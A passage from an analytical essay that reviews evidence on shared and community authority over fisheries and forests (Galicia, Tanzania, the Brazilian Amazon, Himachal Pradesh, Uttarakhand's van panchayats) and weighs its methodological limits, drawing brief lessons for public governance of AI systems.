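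Labels can also make an arrangement sound better than it is. Aguión, Ojea and colleagues (2021), in *Establishing a governance threshold in small-scale fisheries to achieve sustainability*, studied nine fisheries for stalked barnacles, an expensive shellfish harvested from rocks in France, Spain and Portugal. In Galicia and western Asturias, fishers' associations have a good deal of practical control and usually lead daily decisions, such as whether to move to another patch of rock, lower the day's quota or stop harvesting because prices are poor. Galicia's government also helps the associations pay for their own biologists. But the authorities make the final decisions in all nine fisheries, so Aguión and colleagues classed none of them as cooperative.

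They also scored each fishery's governance and compared that with a score for sustainability. The sustainability score was a count of features that Gutiérrez and his co-authors had linked to success, and some of those features concern governance. A link between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that sharing power helps preserve barnacle stocks.

Official definitions can be even looser. The glossary of *Illuminating Hidden Harvests* (FAO, Duke University and WorldFish, 2023) counts consultation that officials expect might lead to action as "formal co-management", even if the policy exists only on paper. A country could therefore meet this definition without giving fishers any power to make decisions.

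The comparisons show that people with a direct stake can often manage something valuable without ruining it, which weakens one objection to binding authority. If fishers with real power usually depleted their stocks, so many cases of improved compliance and stocks would be surprising. The comparisons leave open whether the same people would have done worse if officials had made the decisions themselves after consulting them carefully.

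### Leaders, cohesion and diverse membership

Gutiérrez and his co-authors also found that strong local leadership was the feature most strongly associated with success, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas. Fisheries did best when they had at least eight of the 19 features studied. According to the release, more money should go towards finding leaders and building trust, rather than only imposing rules on fishers from above.

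Enforcement mechanisms and long-term policies mattered less, though an outside enforcer may still be needed. Enforcement in a fishery usually means stopping people from breaking the fishing rules, and a close community can do much of that through social pressure. But social pressure from a fishing village may not be enough to make a government keep its side of an agreement.

The finding about leaders also has more than one possible explanation. A respected leader may persuade people to accept a low quota. But a fishery that is doing well for other reasons may make its leader look good, and officials may prefer to share power with communities that are already well organised. *The importance of interplay between leadership and social capital in shaping outcomes* (2017), a comparison of six Chilean areas where fishers have territorial rights, found that the effect of leadership depended on particular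 parts of social capital, so advice to find a good leader and build trust is probably too simple.

In d'Armengol and colleagues' review, the most influential predictor was whether an arrangement included people with different interests. By their estimate, cases with diverse interests were 8.7 times more likely to improve overall than to stay the same. That figure calls for considerable caution because the uncertainty they report is as large as the estimate itself. They also ran many separate tests, which makes it more likely that some links arose by chance, and they had too little data to separate the effect of diversity from that of other factors.

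Still, there are reasons to expect some benefit. People who helped to make a rule may be more willing to follow it, and d'Armengol and colleagues found better compliance where the members reflected the fishery's social and economic diversity. They also found that arrangements that included community representatives were less likely to reduce conflict. They suggest that the representatives bring existing grievances into the open, which may be uncomfortable but is arguably part of their job.

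Whitehouse and Fowler, by contrast, suspect that co-management works better in small fisheries and becomes harder to sustain as more groups join. Both views could be right. An affected group is more likely to resist the result if it was left out, but including it makes a result harder to reach.

The fisheries evidence is difficult to apply to AI because the people affected by a general-purpose chatbot are more diverse than the users of any fishery, with no common leaders and very little cohesion. Tenants or patients affected by a single rule may be better placed, since some already have organisations that speak for them.

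### Who gained power

Protection from domination is the main reason to prefer binding authority to good consultation, so the most relevant result is how co-management affected inequalities of power. This result is also one of the weakest, because only 14 of d'Armengol and colleagues' 91 cases had any information on it. Co-management reduced the inequalities in four of those cases, reinforced them in three, and ignored them in seven.

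Giving authority to fishers can mean giving it to those who already have the most boats, money or connections. Smallhorn-West and colleagues warn of this problem, known as elite capture, and note that it can leave women worse off where local power is already very unequal. The benefits of co-management may also go to those who already have the most. In the 12 cases with information on how fairly people shared the benefits, sharing became fairer in five, became less fair in three and did not change in four.

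The effect of co-management on inequalities of power may depend heavily on what it replaces. Where it replaced control by the national government, it reduced these inequalities in three cases and left them unchanged in one. Where it replaced customary management by the community, it made them worse in two cases and left them unchanged in two. These are few cases, and d'Armengol and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but the pattern makes sense because sharing power with the government gives some to people who had none and takes some from people who used to run the fishery themselves.

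Smallhorn-West and colleagues mention that some Indigenous peoples and local communities had to give up rights, such as the power to enforce their own claims to fishing grounds, before a government would recognise their co-management in law. Legal recognition is often worth having, but its terms can leave a community with less authority than it had before.

### Problems with the comparisons

Of the 66 cases for which d'Armengol and colleagues had details of the original research design, 54 compared co-management with what came before it and only 23 compared it with control sites. A before-and-after study might show that a village's catches rose after fishers and officials began to decide together, but it can't show whether catches would have risen just as much if the officials had held the same meetings and kept the decision for themselves.

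Co-management often comes with other changes that could also help. Whitehouse and Fowler found that successful arrangements tended to have funding, dedicated staff and support from outside organisations. The two most successful, both in the Philippines, gave fishers more authority but also had enough money to employ local people and restore coastal habitats, including mangroves.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to give similar villages the same money and staff, let some make binding decisions and others only give advice, and count the fish for some years. This would be expensive, and many villages might reasonably object to being limited to advice. None of the four large comparisons includes such a test.

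Many of the results also depend on what fishers told interviewers. Their impressions are good evidence of whether they feel they have influence, and fishers may know the local waters better than any visiting scientist. But their impressions are less reliable evidence of how a fish population has changed over ten years, especially if they have put a lot of work into the arrangement or hope its funding will continue.

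Failed projects may be missing from the published research, because researchers have less reason to write them up and journals have less reason to publish them. Whitehouse and Fowler compared large studies with small ones. The studies that found no improvement or a decline in the management process tended to have the largest samples, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. They asked researchers and organisations for unpublished data, but many were unwilling to release it. D'Armengol and colleagues included only English-language academic publications that described a change in at least one outcome, so they may have missed arrangements that made no difference.

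The large comparisons are not independent of one another either. About a third of Whitehouse and Fowler's cases overlapped with those of Evans and colleagues, and about 40% with those of Gutiérrez and colleagues. When several of the comparisons find that co-management improves participation or compliance, their findings rest partly on the same villages.

### How arrangements ended

D'Armengol and colleagues could establish the stage of 84 cases, nine of which had ended. Five were short-term development projects. Three could not continue because the government lacked commitment or stopped supporting them. The ninth could not cope with natural swings in the fishery and had depleted the stock after three years.

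So only one of the nine arrangements ended because it managed the fish badly. The other eight depended on support from a project or a government that did not last. In Washington, the state could not end the tribes' role by losing interest, because the tribes could take the state back to court. Few of the fishers in these studies seem to have had comparable legal recourse. A government that wants to end co-management may not need to revoke it, because it can stop paying the staff or answering letters.

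Fishers also struggle when the government was never really involved. Whitehouse and Fowler found that many struggling arrangements lacked official recognition, which left communities unable to enforce their rules, while others suffered because governments would not hand over authority. Fishers generally need the state's help to stop outsiders from ignoring local limits, which gives the state power over the fishers.

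Only nine of the arrangements had ended, which is probably too few to show how often shared authority fails. Of the 79 cases with a known age, 63 had lasted 20 years or less, and some had been running for only two years. Many had not yet been through a long run of bad seasons or dealt with a minister who opposed them.

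## Forests where communities hold partial or full rights

Forest laws often separate degrees of community authority more clearly than fisheries agreements do. Some villages share the work, and perhaps the income, in a forest that the state still owns, while others own the forest and make its rules. Tanzania has used both arrangements since the 1990s, but they mostly cover different kinds of forest, which makes it difficult to tell whether communities with more authority get better results. Brazil offers clearer evidence because Indigenous peoples there gain full rights to their land on a known date, although these are mainly rights to keep other people out.

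### Two legal forms in Tanzania

From the German colonial period onwards, officials ran Tanzania's forest reserves mainly by policing them and excluding local people. Officials began testing village management in the mid-1990s, and a new forest policy in 1998 and a Forest Act in 2002 gave it a legal basis.

Under joint forest management, the forest remains a government reserve, and the government and a neighbouring village agree on how to divide the duties and income. Villagers patrol the forest, fight fires and report on what they have done. In return, they can collect some forest products and claim a share of any money from fines, timber or tourism. In the most strictly protected reserves, they may take only dead wood for fuel.

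Under community-based forest management, the forest lies on village land. The elected village council declares it a village reserve and makes by-laws for it, much as village forest councils in northern India had long done. The village is then fully responsible for managing the forest.

| | Joint management | Community-based management |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the forest | Usually central or local government | The village |
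| Village's role | Shares duties and income under an agreement | Makes the by-laws and manages the forest |
| Last formal step | The government signs the agreement | The district council registers the reserve |
| Extent in 2006 | 1.6 million hectares | 2.06 million hectares |
| Most common type of forest | Mountain evergreen forest, rich in species | Miombo, a dry and more open woodland |

On Arnstein's ladder, joint management would be a partnership if both sides signed the agreement and kept to it, and community-based management would come close to citizen control. Differences in outcomes between the two may not be due to the villagers' authority, because the forests were different to begin with. The government chose mountain reserves for joint management largely to protect water supplies and rare species, whereas village woodland was often badly degraded, or had few trees left, before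 the village took charge of it. For this reason, Persha and Meshack (2016) argue in *A triple win?* that neither form is a suitable comparison group for the other.

### What happened to the trees

Early results from Tanzania were encouraging, but they relied on a weak comparison. Between 1997 and 2007, researchers repeatedly measured the trees in 246 plots across 13 forests. The volume of wood rose under both joint and community-based management and fell in the other forests. There were only two other forests, a local government reserve and a stretch of village land that nobody managed, so a single bad fire or a new road could have produced the difference.

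Researchers also compared three jointly managed reserves around the Uluguru Mountains with three similar reserves that the state managed alone. The jointly managed plots averaged 13.8 timber trees, compared with 9.2 in the state's plots, and had 68% fewer freshly cut ones. Signs of fire were six times as common in the state's plots. The fresh stumps are probably the best evidence because they show what people had cut in the previous few months. The trees in the jointly managed plots were also taller and thicker, but trees grow slowly, so those forests may have been in better condition to begin with.

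A larger survey of 49 reserves found a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. People cut fewer trees and poles where joint management had been running longer, especially in the coastal forests.

Later inventories were less favourable. *Impact of decentralised forest management on forest resource conditions in Tanzania* (2012) compared new measurements from six reserves with older ones from the same places. The results were ambiguous. Some evidence suggested that both forms of village involvement had done better than state management, but uncontrolled cutting had continued under both.

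In Babati District, in the north, the trend was much worse. *Forest cover changes, stocking and removals under different decentralized forest management regimes* used satellite images from 1993, 2000 and 2009. In two jointly managed reserves, closed woodland shrank from more than 80% of the area to between 50% and 60%. In two village reserves, it fell from about 70% to almost nothing. The forests where villagers had the most authority therefore lost the largest share of their closed woodland.

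This result counts against the expectation that owners will look after their forests, but it comes from only four forests. The comparison included no state-managed forests, so we can't tell how much woodland the district would have lost anyway. Some of the cutting was also legal. A village that controls its forest can decide to use the wood, so conservationists who support village authority only if the trees are kept do not support binding authority.

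### Duties without a signed agreement

Persha and Meshack tested joint management much more carefully in a study for 3ie. Between 2012 and 2014 they collected data in 68 places with joint management and 42 without it, and surveyed 3,363 households. They did not test community-based management.

The main problem was that officials had not chosen the joint-management sites at random. Those forests were higher, for instance, averaging about 1,330 metres in elevation compared with 820 metres for the others. High forests tend to be harder to reach and clear, so they might have survived under any system. Persha and Meshack therefore looked for comparison sites that had resembled the joint-management sites in elevation, tree cover, distance from a town and several other respects before the programme began. All 68 joint-management sites stayed in the main analysis, but only 22 of the others were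 similar enough to use.

Jointly managed reserves looked significantly better protected in a simple comparison. After Persha and Meshack accounted for these reserves' better condition at the start, they found no significant difference in deforestation from 2000 to 2012. The earlier surveys may well have overstated the benefits of joint management for the same reason.

Even after matching, the joint-management sites had about seven times as many people per hectare of forest, on average, which could have hidden some benefit. The satellite measure records lost tree canopy, so it can miss people removing a few trees at a time. Households in joint-management villages were somewhat more likely to think their forest was improving, but this evidence was weak. Joint management may have slowed the gradual thinning of some forests, but there is no good evidence that it stopped people from clearing them.

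Persha and Meshack found no significant effect on household income either. They estimated a gain of about 30,000 Tanzanian shillings per person a year, with a standard error of 38,000. Households did harvest a slightly wider range of forest products. Those outside the poorest fifth seem to have lost about 17,500 shillings per person a year in forest income, perhaps because they had been selling more of what they cut. Persha and Meshack treat these comparisons between richer and poorer households as only suggestive.

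Only village government clearly improved. Households' satisfaction with the forest committee rose by 18 percentage points, and people who rated it well often cited honest leaders or regular patrols. About 11% of households had helped make forest rules, compared with 3% in other villages. The poorest households also reported better government, though they gained less than the rest.

The committees had plenty of work but little control over money. In the previous year, 95% had monitored the forest or enforced its rules, but only 15% had distributed any income from it and 9% had organised a sale of forest products. Nearly half had no source of funds.

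The government had signed an agreement at only 8% of the joint-management sites. At another 45%, the district council had passed by-laws, and the remaining 47% had been waiting an average of 55 months for the council's approval. Villagers were already patrolling the forest, but without a signed agreement they had no formal legal claim to their share of the income.

This result required no veto. The government kept the benefit of the villagers' work while its commitment stayed informal, and a village that objected had little legal recourse. An AI developer could do much the same by inviting the public to help oversee a model while leaving the agreement on the public's powers in draft.

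The null findings are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if villages held firm rights. Persha and Meshack suggest that signed agreements might encourage villagers to pursue fines for illegal logging or to develop tourism, since they could be more confident of keeping the 30% to 50% of revenue promised in the guidelines. But they suspect that the type of forest is a bigger obstacle. Most joint management takes place in mountain reserves where the government allows almost no harvesting, so even villages with a secure claim to half the income would receive very little.

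### Full rights in the Brazilian Amazon

An Indigenous people in Brazil can live on its land for decades before the state fully recognises its rights. Baragwanath, Bayi and Shinde (2023), in *Collective property rights lead to secondary forest growth in the Brazilian Amazon*, study the process, which has four steps:

1. Anthropologists study the territory and identify its boundaries.
2. FUNAI, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, approves the study.
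3. The Minister of Justice approves the territory.
4. The president confirms it by decree, and officials enter it in the national land registry. This last step is called homologation.

Marking out an Indigenous territory in Brazil can take up to 25 years, according to UC San Diego's *Indigenous Property Rights Protect the Amazon Rainforest*. The country's 1988 constitution required the government to mark out 532 territories by 1993, but fewer than half had entered the process by then. By 2023, 487 of the 726 territories had completed it.

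The wait for the president to sign the decree can endanger the forest. Until then, outsiders can contest the territory, and they have a reason to occupy and clear land there so they can argue in court that recognition would harm them. After the decree, the territory's people have permanent possession of it and exclusive use of its soil, rivers and lakes, and the federal government has a constitutional duty to protect it.

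Recognised territories might keep their trees for reasons unrelated to rights, such as being farther from roads or having poorer soil for farming. To address this, Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to examine land close to the territories' boundaries.

Researchers divided the land into squares a few kilometres wide. Neighbouring squares on opposite sides of a boundary usually have similar rainfall, terrain and distance to the nearest road. If people clear much less forest on the inside, the boundary is a plausible reason. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in the outcome at a dividing line.

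A jump at the boundary could still arise because the people inside had always farmed differently from their neighbours, or because officials had drawn the line around the best-preserved forest. So Baragwanath and Bayi also compared the two sides before and after the president's decree. If the way of life inside were the whole explanation, the gap should appear in both periods.

The territories that had never received a decree served as a further check. Their boundaries appeared on official maps and Indigenous people lived inside them, but without full rights. If mapped boundaries were enough to protect the forest, they should have protected it there too.

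The design would also mislead if presidents tended to sign decrees when deforestation was about to fall anyway, because the decrees would appear to cause the fall. But the number of decrees varied between none and 70 a year with no clear pattern. Baragwanath and colleagues found that past deforestation did not significantly predict how long a territory waited for its decree or whether it received one in a given year. This makes the timing much closer to random than the Tanzanian officials' choice of forests, though not as random as a lottery.

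The Hoover Institution's *Stronger Property Rights Slow Deforestation in the Amazon*, a briefing on the research, estimates that the deforestation rate was 2 percentage points lower in the five years after the decree, compared with a baseline of 3%. In a strip with 1,000 square kilometres of forest, people would clear about 10 square kilometres a year rather than 30. Territories that the minister had approved but the president had not confirmed showed a reduction of only 0.2 points, and those that never received a decree showed none.

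Forest also grew back on previously cleared land. Baragwanath and colleagues estimate that regrowth inside the boundaries was about 5% higher after the decree by their main method and 2.2% higher by another. They found no such effect before the decree.

### How far the Brazilian result reaches

These results are good evidence that the last legal step reduced deforestation near the boundaries. They are local averages, as Baragwanath and Bayi acknowledge, and forest deep inside a large territory may have been in little danger with or without a decree.

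The comparison could also exaggerate the benefit to the Amazon as a whole. If ranchers responded to a decree by clearing land just outside the boundary instead, the gap between the two sides would widen by more than the amount of forest saved. The two sides also differed in other ways, such as fewer people living inside the boundaries. When Baragwanath and colleagues controlled for population and night-time lights, a rough sign of economic development, the effects were somewhat smaller but still statistically significant.

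Other research is mixed. Baragwanath and colleagues cite several papers that found no effect of Indigenous territories on deforestation. But Benzeev, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing tenure of Indigenous lands improved forest outcomes in the Atlantic Forest*, found that legal recognition helped in a different and much more heavily settled part of Brazil.

*Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* found that, relative to untitled land in the Amazon, quilombola land reduced deforestation more than Indigenous territories and other public reserves did. Quilombolas are Afro-Brazilian communities, often descended from people who escaped slavery. From the early 2000s, private ownership was also among the most protective arrangements. So at least part of the reduction in deforestation may come from settling who controls the land, rather than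 from Indigenous management in particular.

The decree gives a community exclusive use of the land, ends most of the disputes that encouraged outsiders to clear it, and makes it possible to get help from the state's monitoring and enforcement agencies. The boundary comparison measures the combined effect of these changes and can't show which contributed most. The decree might do much less in a place where the police never enforced it.

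The community doesn't share management of the forest with the ranchers and loggers outside the boundary. They have no vote on how the community uses it, and the community doesn't have to negotiate an annual plan with them, as Washington's tribes do with the state. Brazil's experience supports giving a group firm control over something that outsiders threaten, but it offers little evidence about whether groups with conflicting interests can make good decisions together.

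A right to exclude also has limits. The federal government still owns most of these territories and keeps the rights to whatever lies underground. Scientific American reported that after homologation, economic activity there requires the consent of both the tribe and the federal government. Baragwanath and colleagues describe a weaker protection, under which outsiders must consult the community and the National Congress before extracting resources. Whether the rule requires consent or consultation could determine whether a community can stop a mine.

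The president's role is another weak point. Jair Bolsonaro was the first president to confirm no territories. During his presidency, a community that already had its decree was in a much stronger position than one that had finished the first three steps and was waiting for a signature.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a deployment rule that covers a particular place. A school or hospital ward could have the right to keep a system out without needing to agree with anyone else about how the system behaves elsewhere. The specification of a general-purpose model is much harder to divide, so the people it affects would need a way to make rules together.

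### Making rules and keeping control

Persha, Agrawal and Chhatre (2011), in *Social and Ecological Synergy*, examined participation in rule-making at 84 forest sites in six countries: Bhutan, India, Kenya, Nepal, Tanzania and Uganda. They wanted to know when a forest could both provide for a village and keep its rarer trees, since villagers' use may reduce those trees and villagers may be shut out of forests where many remain.

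They measured biodiversity by the number of tree species, and livelihoods by the share of households that depended substantially on the forest for subsistence needs such as firewood or fodder. They then classed each forest as above or below average on each measure, compared with others of the same type. Of the forests, 27% were above average on both measures, 13% were below average on both, and the other 60% were above average on one and below average on the other.

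Forests whose users formally took part in making the rules differed greatly from those whose users did not. Persha and colleagues' statistical model also controlled for forest size and the number of households that earned cash from the forest.

| Result | Predicted chance without participation in rule-making | Predicted chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Above average for both trees and livelihoods | 16% | 44% |
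| Above average for only one | 68% | 52% |
| Below average for both | 17% | 5% |

The estimated increase from 16% to 44% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 48 percentage points around the 28-point difference. Participation seemed to matter most in small forests, especially those under 200 hectares, where good results for both trees and people are otherwise hard to achieve.

These findings are correlational. People who know a forest may make better rules for it but, as with fisheries, officials may also prefer to share power where the community is already well organised. In the Tanzanian evaluation, which Lauren Persha also led, the apparent benefit to the forest disappeared once she and Meshack accounted for how the government chose sites. The six-country comparison had no equivalent correction.

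The measures also have weaknesses. A high share of households that depend on a forest may mean that the forest provides a lot, or that people are too poor to buy fuel. The measure of participation recorded only whether a village formally took part in making rules, not whether officials could overrule it. The 44% is therefore evidence for taking part in rule-making, which may or may not amount to binding authority.

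*Community forest governance and synergies among carbon, biodiversity and livelihoods* (2023) found a similar pattern in 314 forests across 15 tropical countries, with the carbon stored in the trees added as a third outcome. Local participation in rule-making again predicted good results on several measures, as did having a formal community association to manage the forest. This makes it less likely that the earlier finding from 84 sites was due to chance, but it does not show whether the participation or the healthy forest came first.

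Neither comparison shows how long people need to stay involved. Fischer, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Forest restoration for environment and well-being is associated with empowered local governance*, studied 430 government tree plantations planted between 1980 and 2018 in the Kangra District of Himachal Pradesh, in northern India. Earlier research there had found that planting brought no significant gain in tree cover on average, so they asked why some plantations had done better than others.

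Fischer and colleagues interviewed people who knew each plantation's history, such as forest guards and elected committee members. They asked whether local people had influenced the choice of species or site at planting, and whether local people still managed the plantation in practice in 2018, for instance by setting rules for its use or punishing people who broke them. Local people had some influence at planting in 333 of the plantations, but they also had continuing control in only 113 of those.

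Dense tree cover grew about a quarter of a percentage point a year faster in those 113 plantations than in the rest, or roughly 10 points over 40 years. The difference became statistically clear only about 20 years after planting. In the other plantations, tree cover barely changed and may have declined slightly.

Households were also more likely to use plantations under lasting local control. Fischer and colleagues paired each of 2,400 households with every plantation in its local government area, nearly eight on average. The chance that a household used a given plantation was 3.7% without lasting local control and 2.3 percentage points higher with it. These chances are low because most households used only one or two plantations, but the relative increase is about 62%.

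Participation only at planting was not linked to either benefit. This is probably the most useful finding for designing AI governance, because a developer that consults the public while drafting a specification involves people at roughly the same stage. The rules are then interpreted and revised for years, and even a well-run consultation may have little lasting effect if the public has no power over those later decisions.

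The Indian evidence can't establish that lasting control caused the trees to grow. Villagers may keep looking after a plantation because it is doing well and stop when the trees die. Fischer and colleagues raise this possibility and warn against assuming that causation runs only one way. They also had too few plantations where people gained control only later to test whether early influence was necessary.

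The villagers' control was also not always a legal right. Fischer and colleagues chose to measure what happened in practice, and local people in the area often influence forestry projects through friendly junior forest officers or political contacts. Villagers with such contacts may have had more say over their trees than many Tanzanian villages had under a formal programme. But if an officer moved to another district, a village that had relied on his goodwill would have no agreement to enforce.

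## Village forest councils in Uttarakhand, and how they lost authority

Villages in Uttarakhand, the state next to Himachal Pradesh, have been able to elect their own forest councils, or van panchayats, since 1931. The law recognises these councils as the managers of particular forests, so their say does not depend on a forest officer's goodwill. For decades they made most of the everyday rules for their forests. The councils still exist, but officials have gradually taken over many of their decisions, in large part because of a programme that was supposed to increase participation.

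### How protest led to the councils

In the nineteenth century, villagers in these hills regarded nearly all the forest as belonging to one village or another. Between 1890 and 1920, the colonial government declared large areas state property to exploit them commercially, and it limited what villagers could take. Large protests followed, as Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2005) recount in *Does Decentralization Work?*. Villagers also set forests on fire, according to *Forests to the People* (Baland, Bardhan and colleagues, 2010).

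The government first responded by lifting the restrictions on most state oak forests, but several villages shared each forest and none had the right to limit the others' use. The oaks quickly deteriorated. The government then let villages form councils. If at least a third of a community applied and the government agreed, the council took charge of a marked-out forest.

By 1998 more than a third of the region's villages had a council forest. In Baland and colleagues' sample, though, villagers had formed 39 of the 45 councils only after encouragement from the forest department.

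The councils' powers came from government rules rather than a treaty or constitution, so the government could rewrite the rules. It did so in 1972, 2001, 2005, 2012 and 2024.

### What the councils could decide

Villagers elect five to nine council members by a show of hands in front of a government official. Elections are supposed to take place every five years. The members decide when people may collect firewood, grass and leaves, and how much they may take. Some councils close parts of the forest in rotation so that the trees can recover.

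Mukherjee's *Community Rights and Statutory Laws* describes the legal division of powers before joint management was introduced. Somanathan and colleagues describe the councils' weaknesses in collecting fines and controlling money.

| Matter | What the council does | What the state controls |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Sets limits and seasons for collecting forest products | Requires a fifth of the forest to be closed to grazing each year |
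| Punishment | Fines people and seizes stray cattle | Approves fines in advance; the council needs officials or a court to collect unpaid ones |
| Staff | Chooses a watchman | Approves the appointment |
| Trees | Distributes wood among villagers | Marks the trees that people may fell |
| Money | Sells grass, fallen twigs and slate locally | Controls the bank account and fixes how the income is divided |

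The 1972 revision had already tightened these controls by ending the transfer of state forest to councils and requiring councils to get permission before felling green trees, even for local use.

The councils never had complete control, and Mukherjee argues that the rules made them responsible for forests without giving them the powers they needed. But they had binding authority over villagers' daily use of the forest. The Hindu's *Colonised Brethren* (2003) describes them as fairly independent in making and applying their rules. Somanathan and colleagues considered villagers far more secure under a council than under joint forest management, because the council had permanent control of its forest.

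When someone refused to pay a fine, going to court was so costly that councils rarely did it and relied on social pressure instead.

### How council forests compared with the state's

Somanathan and colleagues used satellite images and ground surveys to measure crown cover, the share of the ground covered by treetops. Their main image dates from 1998, and they included only forests that had been under the same type of management for at least 15 years. The results therefore describe the councils before joint management could have changed much.

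Council forests were closer to roads than state forests and had about twice as many people nearby, so a simple comparison of the two would have been unfair to the councils. Somanathan and colleagues therefore compared about 270 pairs of strips on opposite sides of the boundaries between the two kinds of forest. Each strip was 50 metres wide and lay 75 metres from the boundary to allow for small errors in the maps.

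The state's strips had about 5 percentage points more crown cover, but they faced north more often. North-facing slopes get less sun and hold more moisture, so trees grow more densely there. The colonial officials who drew the boundaries seem to have kept the better land for the state. After adjusting for this and other differences, Somanathan and colleagues found no significant gap. Council forests had 1.2 points more cover in broadleaved areas and 2.4 points less in pine areas, with standard errors of 2.8 and 3.6 points.

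They also tested whether land near the boundaries was unusual. For each larger block of forest, they estimated the probability that it would belong to the state, given its population, distance from a road and other features. They then compared state and council blocks with similar probabilities. Cover was again almost the same in broadleaved forests. In pine forests it was 9 to 15 points higher under the councils, but when they left out one heavily sampled valley, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

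Somanathan and colleagues found no sign that state forests were thinner when they had more council forest nearby. This is evidence against forest officials' reasonable objection that villagers might be saving their own trees by cutting the state's, which would make the councils look better than they were.

The difference in cost was much larger. In 2002–03 the councils' forests cost 65 rupees per hectare to run, including what the government spent on them, and the state's cost 862. State spending had risen sharply, and with figures from 1995–96 the state's forests cost about six times as much as the councils', rather than 13. In a later version of the study, published in 2009, Somanathan and colleagues put the councils' costs at roughly a tenth of the state's. These figures leave out the time that members spent in meetings, but most councils met no more than once a month, so counting it probably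 wouldn't change the result much.

Baland and colleagues sent ecologists into 399 patches of forest around 83 villages. The ecologists could measure lopping, the cutting of branches for firewood and fodder, which satellites can miss if the top of the tree is intact. The raw averages for council and state forests were similar, but the council forests were probably under more pressure because they were closer to the villages and had more of the broadleaved trees that people prefer.

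Baland and colleagues compared patches around the same village and found that council forests were 20% to 30% less lopped than protected state forests, and roughly similar in other respects. The gap in lopping was about 18 percentage points for councils more than 25 years old and 7 points for newer ones. If villages had turned their best forests into council forests, the newer councils should also show a large advantage.

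Other research is less favourable. Rinki Sarkar, who supervised the fieldwork for Baland and colleagues, studied 45 villages for *Decentralised forest governance in Central Himalayas* (2008) and found no quantitative evidence that people restrained themselves in locally governed forests. Collective rule-breaking seemed common. *Declining Instituted Collective Management Practices and Forest Quality in the Central Himalayas* reports that some once dense council forests in the Kumaon hills had steadily declined, as had the councils' management of them.

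The councils probably protected forests about as well as the forest department did, for much less money. Matching the department isn't a very high standard, since people in 98% of the villages Baland and colleagues studied thought the state monitored firewood collection poorly. But these results don't seem to justify giving the department more control over the councils.

### Joint management comes to the councils' forests

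According to *Forest policy debates through multiple lenses* (Lele, 2019), India began its joint forest management programme in 1990, with encouragement from the Ford Foundation and substantial outside funding. As in Tanzania, villagers help protect a forest in return for some of the income, and the Indian government also pays for plans, guards and tree nurseries.

The forestry research organisation CIFOR thinks the results have probably been positive in many places. This is plausible where a state forest was badly degraded and villagers had no formal role in managing it, because they gained some income and influence, and a reason to let the trees grow back.

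Uttarakhand's version, introduced in 1997, covered forests that belonged to the councils or the revenue department instead of the forest department's own reserves. It therefore gave the state a share of the villages' power, whereas in most of India such an agreement would have given villages a share of the state's. D'Armengol and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in fisheries, where inequalities of power sometimes grew when co-management replaced a community's customary management.

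The World Bank made the programme a condition of a $65 million forestry loan to Uttar Pradesh, the state that then included these hills. Mukherjee reports that villagers had not asked for the programme. Joint management accounted for 30% of the project's budget, and the bank left the forest department to work out how villagers would participate. The department had no experience working with the councils.

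The department chose which villages would join. A team of three forest officials and two "social motivators" from non-governmental organisations then drew up a plan for each village. Council leaders who had managed forests for decades had no role as advisers.

Where there was no council, the rules allowed for a new village forest committee. The head of the local village assembly became its president and a forest guard became its secretary, and the two jointly held the bank account. An assembly could cover several villages, so both might live outside the village whose forest they ran. Where a council already existed, the programme could work through it. But political science researcher Ankit Mishra wrote in Down To Earth in 2026 that the department also set up parallel committees over forests that councils already managed, leaving it unclear who was in charge.

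Meanwhile, officials created many new councils. Nainital District had 61 at independence in 1947 and 495 by 1999. Some of this growth was gradual, but Mukherjee describes a sudden increase when the joint-management money arrived. Somanathan and colleagues mention many "paper" councils, which the government created without the villagers' informed consent.

A new policy required each village to have its own council, so officials split up some councils that several villages had run together. One village might end up with all the fodder trees and its neighbour with only pine. The villages had worked out how to share these forests, and Mukherjee reports that the division caused new conflicts between them.

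### How the women of Pakhi lost their forest

Pakhi is a village in Chamoli District, where the Chipko movement against commercial logging began in the early 1970s. Its elected council received the right to manage a 240-hectare forest in 1958, but for years the local women's welfare association managed the forest instead. Women collected nearly all the fuel, fodder and water, so they had the most to lose if the forest deteriorated.

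The women decided when to open the forest for collecting grass, leaves and firewood, avoiding the busiest times for farm work. They set the fines, used voluntary contributions to pay a woman to guard the forest, and repaired the boundary wall themselves. CIFOR reports that the forest was always in good condition under their management.

The joint-management project arrived in August 1999 with a large budget. Men who had left the work to the women now took an interest. They used the project's money to hire three male guards, dismissed the woman, and at first kept all the paid work in the tree nursery for themselves. The women got some of those jobs only after strong protests. Nobody seems to have consulted the women before the village leaders joined the programme.

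The men didn't gain control of the forest either, because the forest department now made the main decisions. The council's president said villagers had gone from managing the forest to supplying information for the department's plans and working as paid labourers. WRM's *India*, an article by a group that campaigns for forest communities, quotes one woman's complaint that "the men have made a deal over our village forest".

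The women were especially vulnerable because the legal right belonged to the elected council and not to their association, so they kept control only as long as the men didn't want it. The council then agreed to a project that left the important decisions to the department. The villagers needed the money, but according to CIFOR they did not realise that accepting it would mean losing control.

Both accounts draw on one article by Madhu Sarin, a researcher and critic of the programme, so they aren't evidence of how often this happened. Pakhi does show that a community can give up its authority without anyone formally taking it away.

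### From the 2001 rules to the 2024 amendments

The councils lost more authority when their rules were revised in 2001. The Hindu reported that the revision gave heavy powers to the divisional forest officer, the official in charge of forests in an area. Somanathan and colleagues note that Sarin and several co-authors also pointed out that it eroded the councils' autonomy.

The campaigner Tarun Joshi says in IndiaSpend's *How Van Panchayats, Meant To Protect Uttarakhand's Forests, Are Losing Their Relevance* that councils across the state protested against joint management and the government dropped it in 2003. Parts of the programme may have survived, because Mishra was still calling in 2026 for the government to dissolve the programme's committees wherever councils were working. Ending the programme did not restore the councils' earlier independence, and Joshi says the forest and revenue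 departments both still interfere.

The state began a more promising reform in 2020. Officials corrected land records, revived elections and consulted widely on new rules. By March 2023 they had a draft with 58 amendments, which would have given councils direct sources of revenue and moved more decisions to the villages. In March 2024 the state instead changed only 15 rules, without consulting the public.

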